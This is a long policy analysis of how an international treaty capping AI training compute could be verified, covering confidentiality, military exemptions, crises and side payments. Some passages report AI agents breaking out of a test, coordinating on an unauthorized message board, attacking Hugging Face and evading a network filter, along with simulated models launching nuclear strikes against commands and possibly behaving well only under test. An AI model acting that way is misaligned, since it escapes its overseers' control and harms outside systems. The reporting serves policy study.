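Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed auditing software mainly protect company secrets such as model weights, training methods and customer data. Military planners may care more about where a country's computing power is, how much it has and what would disable it. States would have to declare much of this under a chip treaty, so these tools can't hide it. Governments have sometimes accepted that kind of exposure, as Washington and Moscow did under START I. They might try to limit it by excluding military sites, but each side would then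 wonder what the other was doing there.

Companies already share some of their secrets with outsiders under contract. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors much deeper access to companies' private information.

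These arrangements depend on penalties that would not deter a foreign intelligence service. An auditor who leaks secrets can expect to be sued and lose her clients, whereas a Chinese official who took an American company's training methods home might be promoted. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA reduce this danger by using international inspectors who owe a duty of confidentiality, although a government could still recruit one of them as a spy.

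The MIRI agreement instead gives both governments everything the inspectors learn. This reassures each government that nobody is hiding evidence from it, but it also gives American companies' secrets to a state that supports their competitors. Under a treaty that met Daley's requirement, someone would have to filter the evidence before the governments saw it, and both governments would have to trust whoever did so.

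Confidential computing has the opposite weakness. The industry developed it for commercial customers, who want to keep their data from the company that rents them a server and are willing to trust the chipmaker. Under a treaty, the server may belong to a government that can take it apart, and a rival government may not trust an American chipmaker. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted the secret keys these systems rely on by fitting a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's version as the most relevant available but concludes that treaty verification would need further research.

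AI companies already risk losing secrets to their own staff and to hackers. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. Inspectors would add to this risk, but a host could watch a few foreign visitors more closely than it watches thousands of employees.

How much added risk a government would tolerate depends on what it thinks the treaty would prevent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, concludes that an agreement could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. In the earlier illustration, a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% would accept a ceiling even if the burden of monitoring tripled, while one who put it at 1% would refuse even if monitoring imposed no burden,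 so better privacy technology would not change that leader's decision.

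## Can military computing be exempted?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and a rival could exploit their secrets in a war. Washington and Beijing may therefore refuse to join a treaty that covers military and intelligence data centers. But if the treaty exempts those sites, either government can move banned training to a military base and keep inspectors out.

### What a small exemption would allow

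Suppose a treaty exempts one military data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, the site reaches MIRI's ceiling in about three days:

10^24 FLOP / (10,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

MIRI's faster assumptions shorten this to 1.2 days. The chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, roughly as much as three or four F-35 fighters, so a great power's defense ministry could easily afford them.

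Retraining an existing model would be even quicker. The MIRI agreement limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 10,000 chips can perform in seven hours. Governments that already run commercial models on classified networks could keep improving them there.

MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site of this size, but a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what its chips are computing.

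### What the blueprints provide for military sites

The MIRI agreement contains no military exemption. Its chip rule covers every cluster above the limit in a state's jurisdiction, and its ceiling on training applies to governments as well as companies. The only concession for sensitive sites would be lighter inspections.

Scher and colleagues expect some armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They argue that someone must still verify that these agencies' sites aren't used for dangerous work. They also concede that the agreement could suffer if other members thought lighter monitoring of these sites was unfair.

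Even the lighter treatment would be risky for a military, because the technical body could order it to switch off its chips if it withheld too much. The United States and China, the two strongest military powers, could in practice exempt themselves by vetoing such an order or a challenge inspection of their bases, but France and India could not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state a veto over challenge inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

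The MIRI draft does not address military use of permitted models. Armed forces could presumably keep using existing models to plan operations or choose targets, as long as they did no banned training. The draft's list of possible exceptions to the ceiling does not mention defense, and China could veto any exception for the Pentagon.

The If Anyone Builds It draft has the same basic chip rule, and neither that rule nor its article on training exempts armed forces. An exception to the ceiling would need a two-thirds majority of its 15-member council. The United States would therefore need nine other votes for a large military training run, and it could not veto an inspection of one of its bases.

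An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the problem to later negotiators. Article V would require states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware and accept verification that can detect "undeclared or secret facilities", but a separate protocol would set the rules for visits by independent evaluators. Governments could sign such a treaty, and so promise this verification, before agreeing whether the evaluators may enter a military base.

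### One cluster, several customers

An AI chip multiplies numbers the same way whether it is used to diagnose cancer or to pick military targets. A cloud company can rent the same cluster to a bank, an intelligence agency and an army in turn, without changing the hardware. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts together worth up to $9 billion. These companies keep the most secret work in separate facilities, but less sensitive military work can run in the same buildings as commercial work.

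A company can also train a model in a commercial data center and then copy it onto a classified network. Google agreed in April 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites. The Pentagon also uses models from several other suppliers. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta.

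*Mind the Gap* (2024) criticizes proposals for limiting the spread of AI for overlooking how commercial models can help with intelligence, surveillance and targeting. This overlap would complicate a treaty exemption for "military computing." If the exemption depended on who owned the data center, a government could buy one from a company, and if it depended on the customer, a company that wanted to exceed the ceiling could seek a defense contract.

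The overlap also weakens the case for an exemption. Armed forces can use copies of models that companies trained under inspection, so they do not need their own training sites. They would need an exemption only to train large models that the treaty prohibited for everyone else, or to hide their work with smaller ones.

### Can anyone verify what a military model will do?

A treaty could allow some military uses of AI and ban others instead of exempting whole buildings. Inspectors would then have to determine what a model does. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody can yet do this reliably.

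Earlier inspectors could measure something physical, such as the neutrons from a warhead, but examining a model's weights does not similarly reveal whether it would recommend a nuclear strike. Researchers have made some progress on methods for working out what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods have not produced evidence that experts generally accept.

Testing a model's behavior is also difficult. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These results show that an inspector could watch many peaceful runs and miss the rare dangerous one, although simulations do not show how a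 real command system would behave. A model might also behave well only when it detects a test.

Fujimoto and Benz reviewed other people's experiments and did not test an inspection method themselves. Their conclusion is a problem for a treaty that permits "safe" military AI, but it matters less for a development ceiling, which applies regardless of how the finished model behaves.

According to Help Net Security, a monitoring system limited to military AI could track each country's computing power the way inspectors now track nuclear material. This would give inspectors something to measure, but states would first have to separate their military computing from the rest.

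Inspectors could instead examine weapons. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers how to check whether a machine such as a drone contains AI and which of its functions the AI could control. Inspectors could do this without entering a data center, but they would learn nothing about training.

So far, governments have mostly promised to check their own military systems. The American declaration of November 2023 on military AI asks states to make their methods, data and designs auditable by their own defense personnel, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). No means of verification was published for Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or for the broader understanding that Bessent described in November 2026.

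### How earlier treaties made room for the military

Nuclear treaties contain an explicit military exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most members from building nuclear explosives but not from powering submarines with reactors. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw uranium from inspection for a military use that is not a weapon.

Paragraph 14 of that agreement sets the conditions. The state must tell the IAEA what it is doing and promise not to make explosives from the material. It must also report the amount and composition of the material it has withdrawn. The two sides agree on when inspections will stop and resume, but the IAEA gets no classified information about the military activity and cannot approve or reject it.

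The exemption could prevent inspectors from checking material suitable for bombs for decades. The reactor of an American *Virginia*-class submarine runs for about 33 years without refueling. Outside experts think it contains several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as enough for a possible bomb. For half a century no state used the exemption, so its weakness caused little harm. But Australia and Brazil, which plan to operate nuclear submarines, have now begun to negotiate arrangements with the IAEA.

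A similar clause for AI chips would give even less assurance. Inspectors can measure how much uranium is left in returned submarine fuel, but a returned chip carries no lasting record of what it computed, and the military may already have copied the trained model elsewhere.

The nuclear-armed states have broader exemptions. President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to accept inspections of American facilities, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The American agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, excludes activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities qualify. It has offered nearly 300 facilities, but the IAEA inspects only a few of them. China chooses which civilian facilities to offer.

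Because of these exclusions, the IAEA can confirm only that material in the places it selected stayed in peaceful use or left inspection under the agreed rules, not that the United States or China has stopped making bombs. This does little damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows both countries to have bombs. But the same gap would defeat the purpose of a development ceiling, which is supposed to bind the two countries most able to exceed it.

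The third precedent is the president's power under American law to refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no matching exemption, so a refusal could put the United States in breach. Other members also would not know whether the president was protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a weapon.

This power has done little visible harm, because no member has requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors also gave other countries strong evidence of compliance by watching the United States destroy its declared chemical weapons, a job it finished in 2023. They could not verify the destruction of an AI capability in the same way, because a government could keep a copy of the model.

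### Possible compromises

One compromise would let armed forces use AI in secret but prevent them from training large models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. In their example, each group of 128 chips exchanges data quickly within the group but has only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups normally requires. Inspectors would have to see the cables, but they would not need to see the code.

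The size of each group determines how quickly it could reach the training limits. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach the training ceiling, but only 23 days to reach the lower limit for retraining an older model. A group of 16 would need six months to reach the lower limit. Its memory could hold a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight, with little room to spare, so armed forces could still run very large models. New training methods that need less communication would make small groups a weaker safeguard.

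A treaty could also exempt a fixed number of chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows each member up to one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. That is enough for research but far too little to fight a war with. Members must declare the facilities that produce these chemicals and admit inspectors.

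It is hard to find a similarly harmless number of AI chips. The following figures are based on 40% utilization and the assumption that a military could link all its exempt chips.

| Exempt H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Largest run possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 0.2 times the ceiling |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 1.3 times the ceiling |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 13 times the ceiling |
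| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 126 times the ceiling |

An exemption would have to be capped at about 80 H100-equivalents to keep a military below the ceiling for a year. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers exceeds that, because it holds 72 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. An exemption this small would offer armed forces almost nothing. A cap of 10,000 would be more attractive, but it would let them build the models the treaty was meant to prevent.

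Governments would more readily accept monitors who stayed outside the building. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, but they had no right to enter the factory. Inspectors at a military data center could similarly count incoming chips and measure the electricity supply.

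An Uppsala University (2026) analysis of how arms control treaties match verification to risk favors lighter measures of this kind for AI, such as reports and agreed triggers. These would be useful against a secret expansion of a military site but poor at detecting a banned run on chips that inspectors had already counted. Scher and Thiergart think it is "likely difficult" to identify a chip's activity from its power consumption when a state is trying to cheat. A run at the ceiling would use less than 1% of the electricity that 10,000 busy chips consume in a year, so it would not stand out in the annual total.

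Intelligence agencies might fill part of the gap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. The MIRI draft also offers asylum to insiders who report violations, because Scher and colleagues doubt that spies could always see inside a military facility. But governments would be reluctant to rely on insiders and might call them traitors.

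The remaining option is to exchange visits by inspectors whom both governments have vetted. The MIRI draft already requires both the inspected state and the accuser to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. Inspectors at a military site could use managed access to count chips and check the limits on the chips' connections.

The United States and Russia have accepted inspections at some of their most sensitive military bases. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia refused to resume them and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

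China has never given American inspectors comparable access to its nuclear forces. Under a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian countries, however, it has allowed foreign officers to inspect some of its military forces, though only conventional units near the shared borders.

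## Would a crisis change what governments accept?

The refusals described so far come from governments that have never faced an AI disaster, and some treaty supporters hope that one would change their minds. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that no government would adopt strict global limits tomorrow, but predicts that political opinion could shift very quickly if a powerful AI system terrified American and Chinese officials. In this debate, a "warning shot" is an event that reveals a larger danger while leaving time to act on it.

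Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that a crisis could change what governments accept, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They discuss binding AI rules in general and do not propose a development ceiling. They think Washington has no reason to use a treaty to limit an industry it could regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot let outsiders access model weights and training. They argue that a crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction more damaging, giving governments less time to decide and weakening the people who normally block decisions.

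### How a disaster could change the calculation

A crisis would lead leaders to see more danger shared with their rivals, until the terms they now refuse looked better than carrying on as before. Inspections would still be just as intrusive, because a foreign official in a data center would learn as much after a crisis as before it.

In the earlier illustration, the leading state accepts a ceiling once it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 5%. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a president who starts at 1% would pass that threshold after an event that is at least 5.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A president who starts at 0.01% would need an event more than 550 times as likely. The same disaster could therefore persuade a leader who was already worried without persuading a skeptic.

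People would also have to blame AI development itself, rather than one careless company or malicious user. *Will there be warning shots?*, from treaty supporters at If Anyone Builds It, doubts that they would. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and ask to move faster on AI for defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether anyone would trace a pandemic caused by such a weapon to AI. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the disputed origin of COVID-19 one reason that pandemic produced so little cooperation.

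The United States and China would then have to draw the same lesson. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to join a treaty out of fear for its own people. The history of the atomic bomb is less encouraging. Even after Hiroshima, Washington and Moscow could not agree on terms for complete nuclear disarmament, though the essay *Warning shots* notes that both claimed to want it.

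According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous, especially between rich and poor countries. If a Chinese model caused the disaster, Washington might decide that China should not have such models. That would be an argument for tighter export controls but no reason for Americans to limit themselves.

Finally, someone would need to have a workable draft ready, because attention soon moves on. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements. Governments would settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance in advance. They would leave other parts modular, so that negotiators could fit them to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerants that warm the climate and was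 fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it. But no sudden disaster preceded Kigali, so it is better evidence that early drafting helps than that a crisis changes what governments accept.

An article in TIME proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which states could sign before a crisis because it would not restrict existing AI. Its restrictions would apply only to systems that came close to escaping human control. A developer could still build a more general system by showing a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002%. The treaty would require little of governments at first, but nobody knows how to measure so small a risk, so governments could easily disagree about when the restrictions should begin.

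### MIRI's staged plan

Scher and colleagues want governments to have measures ready for when world leaders decide to act. Besides the draft agreement, they describe six stages that could lead to it. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and they do not name a crisis that would move governments from one stage to the next.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both governments would start tracking chips, declare some of what they found, and fund research on verification.

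In the second stage, they would open secure lines between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports. The reports would describe the purpose, capabilities and hardware of each side's most consequential AI systems and give the locations of its data centers, but would leave out model weights and algorithms. Each side would also notify the other before starting its largest training runs.

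The two governments would wait until the third stage to negotiate over the development ceiling, chip consolidation and research limits, and to test ways of monitoring each other's chips. The agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the world would use the pause to solve the safety problems and eventually build superintelligence safely.

The early stages would save time in a crisis, because officials who had already exchanged data center locations and worked together on verification could move to inspections much sooner. An early start matters because robust chip monitoring may take two to five years to develop, longer than public alarm is likely to last.

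But the first two stages require no foreign inspectors and impose no ceiling. The two governments could complete both and still refuse the third. The AI incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles part of stage two, but it did not include the annual reports or the notice of training runs.

### What earlier crises produced

On October 28, 1962, at the end of the most dangerous week of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba and let UN representatives verify it. Fear of war had persuaded Moscow to accept inspectors, but on Cuban territory rather than its own. Fidel Castro refused to admit them, so the United States settled for aerial photographs and for counting the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

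By the following August, the two powers had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The test ban built on negotiations that began in 1958. But the crisis did not settle their disagreement about inspectors on Soviet soil, so the ban left out underground tests. American teams began inspecting Soviet missile bases only in 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

The years just before that treaty offer better support for the crisis argument. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had adopted one convention on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping those affected, but neither created inspections. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later said the accident had deepened his fear of nuclear war, and in December 1987 he signed the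 missile treaty. However, he had already offered on-site inspections in January 1986, before the accident, so Chernobyl was at most one of his reasons.

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors almost anywhere. They arrived within six weeks and soon uncovered the program. As Scher and colleagues note, Iraq's failure to cooperate eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998. These extremely intrusive terms came quickly, but the Council imposed them on a defeated country, and no coalition could safely treat the United States or China this way.

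The discovery also exposed a weakness in the IAEA's ordinary inspections, which focused on sites that governments had declared. In May 1997, six years later, the agency's board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access. States could decline it, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have. The United States did not bring its version into force until 2009, and it kept its national security exclusion. The strongest new obligations fell on countries without nuclear weapons that chose to accept them.

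Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 financial crisis is a more hopeful precedent. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to respond. About two years later, governments agreed on the Basel III rules, which set how much capital banks must hold. Both the United States and China follow these rules, but national regulators apply them to their own banks, so neither country had to let the other's officials inspect its banks.

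| Crisis | What followed | Who had to accept inspectors | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline and partial test ban | Neither great power | 8 to 10 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on warning and assistance | Nobody | 5 months |
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections almost anywhere in Iraq | Iraq, after losing a war | 6 weeks |
| Iraq, 1991 | Stronger IAEA inspections | States that agreed to them | 6 years |
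| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III bank rules | No state had to admit a rival's officials | About 2 years |

None of these crises led rival great powers to open their own territory to each other's inspectors within a year.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks without constant human direction) broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

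In another case, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Over several months, agents from major companies also got into the websites of research institutions and multiple government agencies, according to Pointer (2026) in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

The companies responded by slowing some of their work. On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25 OpenAI had announced a broader halt to work in which its most capable models used tools. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts this as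 the company's second training pause since July. OpenAI also canceled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions are some evidence against the view that competition makes any halt impossible. The companies accepted delays with no guarantee that Chinese laboratories would do the same. But the pauses were temporary, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A ceiling that might last for decades, with Chinese inspectors checking compliance, would be much harder to accept.

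Some company leaders went further and called for the whole industry to slow down so that regulation could catch up. In September, Koh and Walton (2026) responded to their warnings in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, which urged immediate international legal efforts to regulate AI.

The American public was worried too. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC from September 24 to 28, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

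The incidents may have had little effect on these opinions. In July 2023, 72% of American voters already preferred to slow AI development, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported that 77% of respondents to another survey, in 2025, wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. The three polls asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend, but they give no sign that the break-ins transformed public opinion. Support for slower development also does not imply support for letting Chinese officials into American data centers.

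Governments changed their positions least. Trump still opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and relied on the companies' voluntary accord. Members of both parties in Congress proposed rules, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon. Washington and Beijing did open their AI dialogue and incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack. But they were planning talks by July, so it is hard to say how much the attack contributed.

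Other governments were more active, though they did not commit to intrusive terms either. On November 9 the leaders of Britain, Japan and Finland joined French President Emmanuel Macron in backing a call for independent assessments and better reporting of incidents. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it and promised to prepare ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

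Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney then called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Such oversight could eventually include inspectors, but it could equally mean a panel that reads government reports.

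The incidents were probably too small to settle the question. They met one condition unusually well, because OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the known damage was to computer systems, with no reported deaths. The best-known targets were American, so Beijing could treat the attacks as a failure by American companies. The agents had often escaped from faulty tests, so companies could promise better tests without giving up larger models. Four months is also short for diplomacy, even by the standards of the missile crisis.

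### When a crisis makes agreement harder

A frightening event can also make governments race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared that its rockets could carry nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill to help the country catch up, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Americans were reacting to a rival's success rather than an accident. If a Chinese model disabled American banks, Washington might likewise see the attack as proof that China was ahead and spend more on its own models.

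The missile crisis had a similar effect alongside the test ban. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970. It had planned some of this expansion before the crisis, but having to back down over Cuba strengthened the case for it.

A crisis could therefore raise both the fear of catastrophe and the value leaders place on winning. In the earlier illustration, a leader who valued victory at 1,000 points would refuse a ceiling unless she put the risk above 55%. If a disaster raised her estimate from 1% to 20% but also convinced her that the winner would dominate the world, she would keep racing.

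Governments might also respond by taking over the leading laboratories. After Hiroshima, Congress put nuclear technology under government control and made it so secret that the United States stopped sharing it even with Britain, its wartime partner. A government that owned its AI laboratories could order them to stop more easily than it can now. But if it moved the work to classified sites, foreign inspectors would have more trouble getting in. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government AI facilities exist today, but they worry that governments will build them once they understand the stakes.

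The disaster itself could leave governments unable to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic might overwhelm them without doing much to slow AI companies. By the time officials could turn to a treaty, the technology might have advanced too far.

Scher and colleagues give a further reason not to wait. Their agreement mainly controls training, so it must begin before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a model already existed, governments would also have to control who ran it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

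Better algorithms would add to the problem. If they cut the compute needed for training to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. A developer could then train it without permission under the MIRI agreement. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do this in about three days.

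## Could side payments win consent?

Even without a disaster, a state that refuses a treaty's terms as written might accept them if another state also offered something it wanted, such as advanced chips or lower tariffs. Such a benefit is called a side payment. When the benefit comes from a different area of policy, diplomats call the practice issue linkage.

### When is there a bargain to be had?

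A side payment moves value from one state to another without creating any, so it can win consent only if the treaty makes the two states better off in total. The state that gains can then compensate the other and still benefit.

The earlier illustration of a leader and a laggard gives a sense of how much room there might be. On its assumptions, the ceiling is worth 40 points to each state, while racing is worth 70 − 570*q* to the leader and 30 − 530*q* to the laggard, where *q* is the risk of catastrophe. It follows that:

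payment the leader needs = 30 − 570*q*

most the laggard can pay = 10 + 530*q*

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader needs | Laggard can pay up to | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 10 | None |
| 1% | 24.3 | 15.3 | None |
| 2% | 18.6 | 20.6 | 2 points |
| 3% | 12.9 | 25.9 | 13 points |
| 5% | 1.5 | 36.5 | 35 points |

At a risk of 2%, any payment between 18.6 and 20.6 points leaves both states better off. At zero risk no payment does, because the race and the ceiling each divide the same 100 points between the two states, and under the ceiling they also lose 20 points to monitoring.

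Side payments matter only when the risk is between about 1.8%, where a bargain becomes possible, and 5.3%, above which the leader would sign without being paid. They would matter even less to a leader who expected the winner to dominate the world. If winning were worth 1,000 points, payments from the laggard would lower the risk at which the leader signed from 55% to 46%.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If the laggard put the risk at 5% and the leader put it at 1%, the laggard could pay 36.5 points, more than the 24.3 the leader would need. But a laggard that saw no danger would pay at most 10, and the leader would accept that only if the leader put the risk above 3.5%. Beijing's public statements are closer to the second case. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times'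 *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

The leader must also believe that the payment will arrive. The bargain at 2% fails if the leader expects to lose more than a tenth of the largest payment the laggard could afford, either because the laggard stops paying or because the benefit is worth less to the leader than it costs the laggard to provide. Timing makes this worse, because a country that stops training large models gives up its lead within months but might receive tariff cuts over decades.

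Ukraine's experience shows that a payment made in stages can be more reliable than a promise about future conduct. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send Russia the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations in stages as the warheads left, so neither side had to trust the other for long. Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia broke that promise in 2014, long after the last warhead had gone.

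### What could Washington and Beijing offer each other?

In the illustration, the laggard pays the leader, so China would pay the United States. Most published ideas about incentives assume the reverse, because they offer access to chips such as Nvidia's. Washington already controls that access, so China could not use it as payment.

China could offer lower tariffs, larger purchases of American goods, easier access to its market, or a guaranteed supply of the critical minerals it dominates. It already uses some of these in ordinary trade talks. The two governments have worked on lowering barriers to $30 billion of goods from each side, according to The Business Times. A tariff cut of 20 percentage points on those goods would save about $6 billion a year in each direction. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for a single AI infrastructure project, Stargate, although Dodge and Hochberg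 note that actual spending has fallen far behind. Tariff cuts on the present scale could not compensate the United States for giving up its lead, though they might help if Washington were already close to signing.

Some critics doubt that China has anything suitable to offer. Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Fox News during the Biden administration that "we don't get anything from a deal", referring to AI agreements with China in general. He also feared that American companies would trade away any leverage they had for access to Chinese customers. A treaty's supporters might see that access as an opportunity, since companies that stood to gain a large market would have a reason to lobby the Senate for the treaty. But those companies might not be the ones that had to stop training AI models.

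The United States would need to offer China a side payment only if Beijing were the reluctant side, perhaps because it disliked inspections or preferred to follow closely behind American companies. Relaxed export controls are the obvious offer, and the MIRI draft already includes a version of this, since members could normally buy finished AI chips from one another. A development ceiling would make the offer less valuable, because China could use the extra chips to run existing models for more customers but could not lawfully use them to train larger ones. The extra chips would also speed up any prohibited training if China violated the treaty.

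Security guarantees are harder still to offer. Beijing probably wants concessions over Taiwan most, but any US president who offered them would be bargaining with the security of the island that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

| Offer | Who could give it to whom | How easily the giver could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs or larger purchases | Either great power to the other | Within weeks |
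| Critical minerals | China to the United States | Within weeks, unless the buyer has stockpiles |
| Chips sold outright | The United States to China or smaller states | Hard to recover after delivery, though future sales can stop |
| Rented computing | Either great power to smaller states | Almost at once |
| Copies of permitted AI models | Leading AI states to others | Impossible once delivered |
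| Security guarantees | A great power to smaller states | At any time, often when the recipient most needs them |

Many of these offers also depend on who is in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and MIRI expects its proposed halt to last for decades. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the same newspaper that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents.

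### Offers to smaller AI states

Countries such as Brazil, Poland and Malaysia have little prospect of winning the AI race, so they would give up less than the leading powers by accepting a ceiling. They also depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging them to join with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with economic sanctions as a fallback. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. They propose no comparable payment for those two countries, saying only that the agreement must accommodate their strategic interests.

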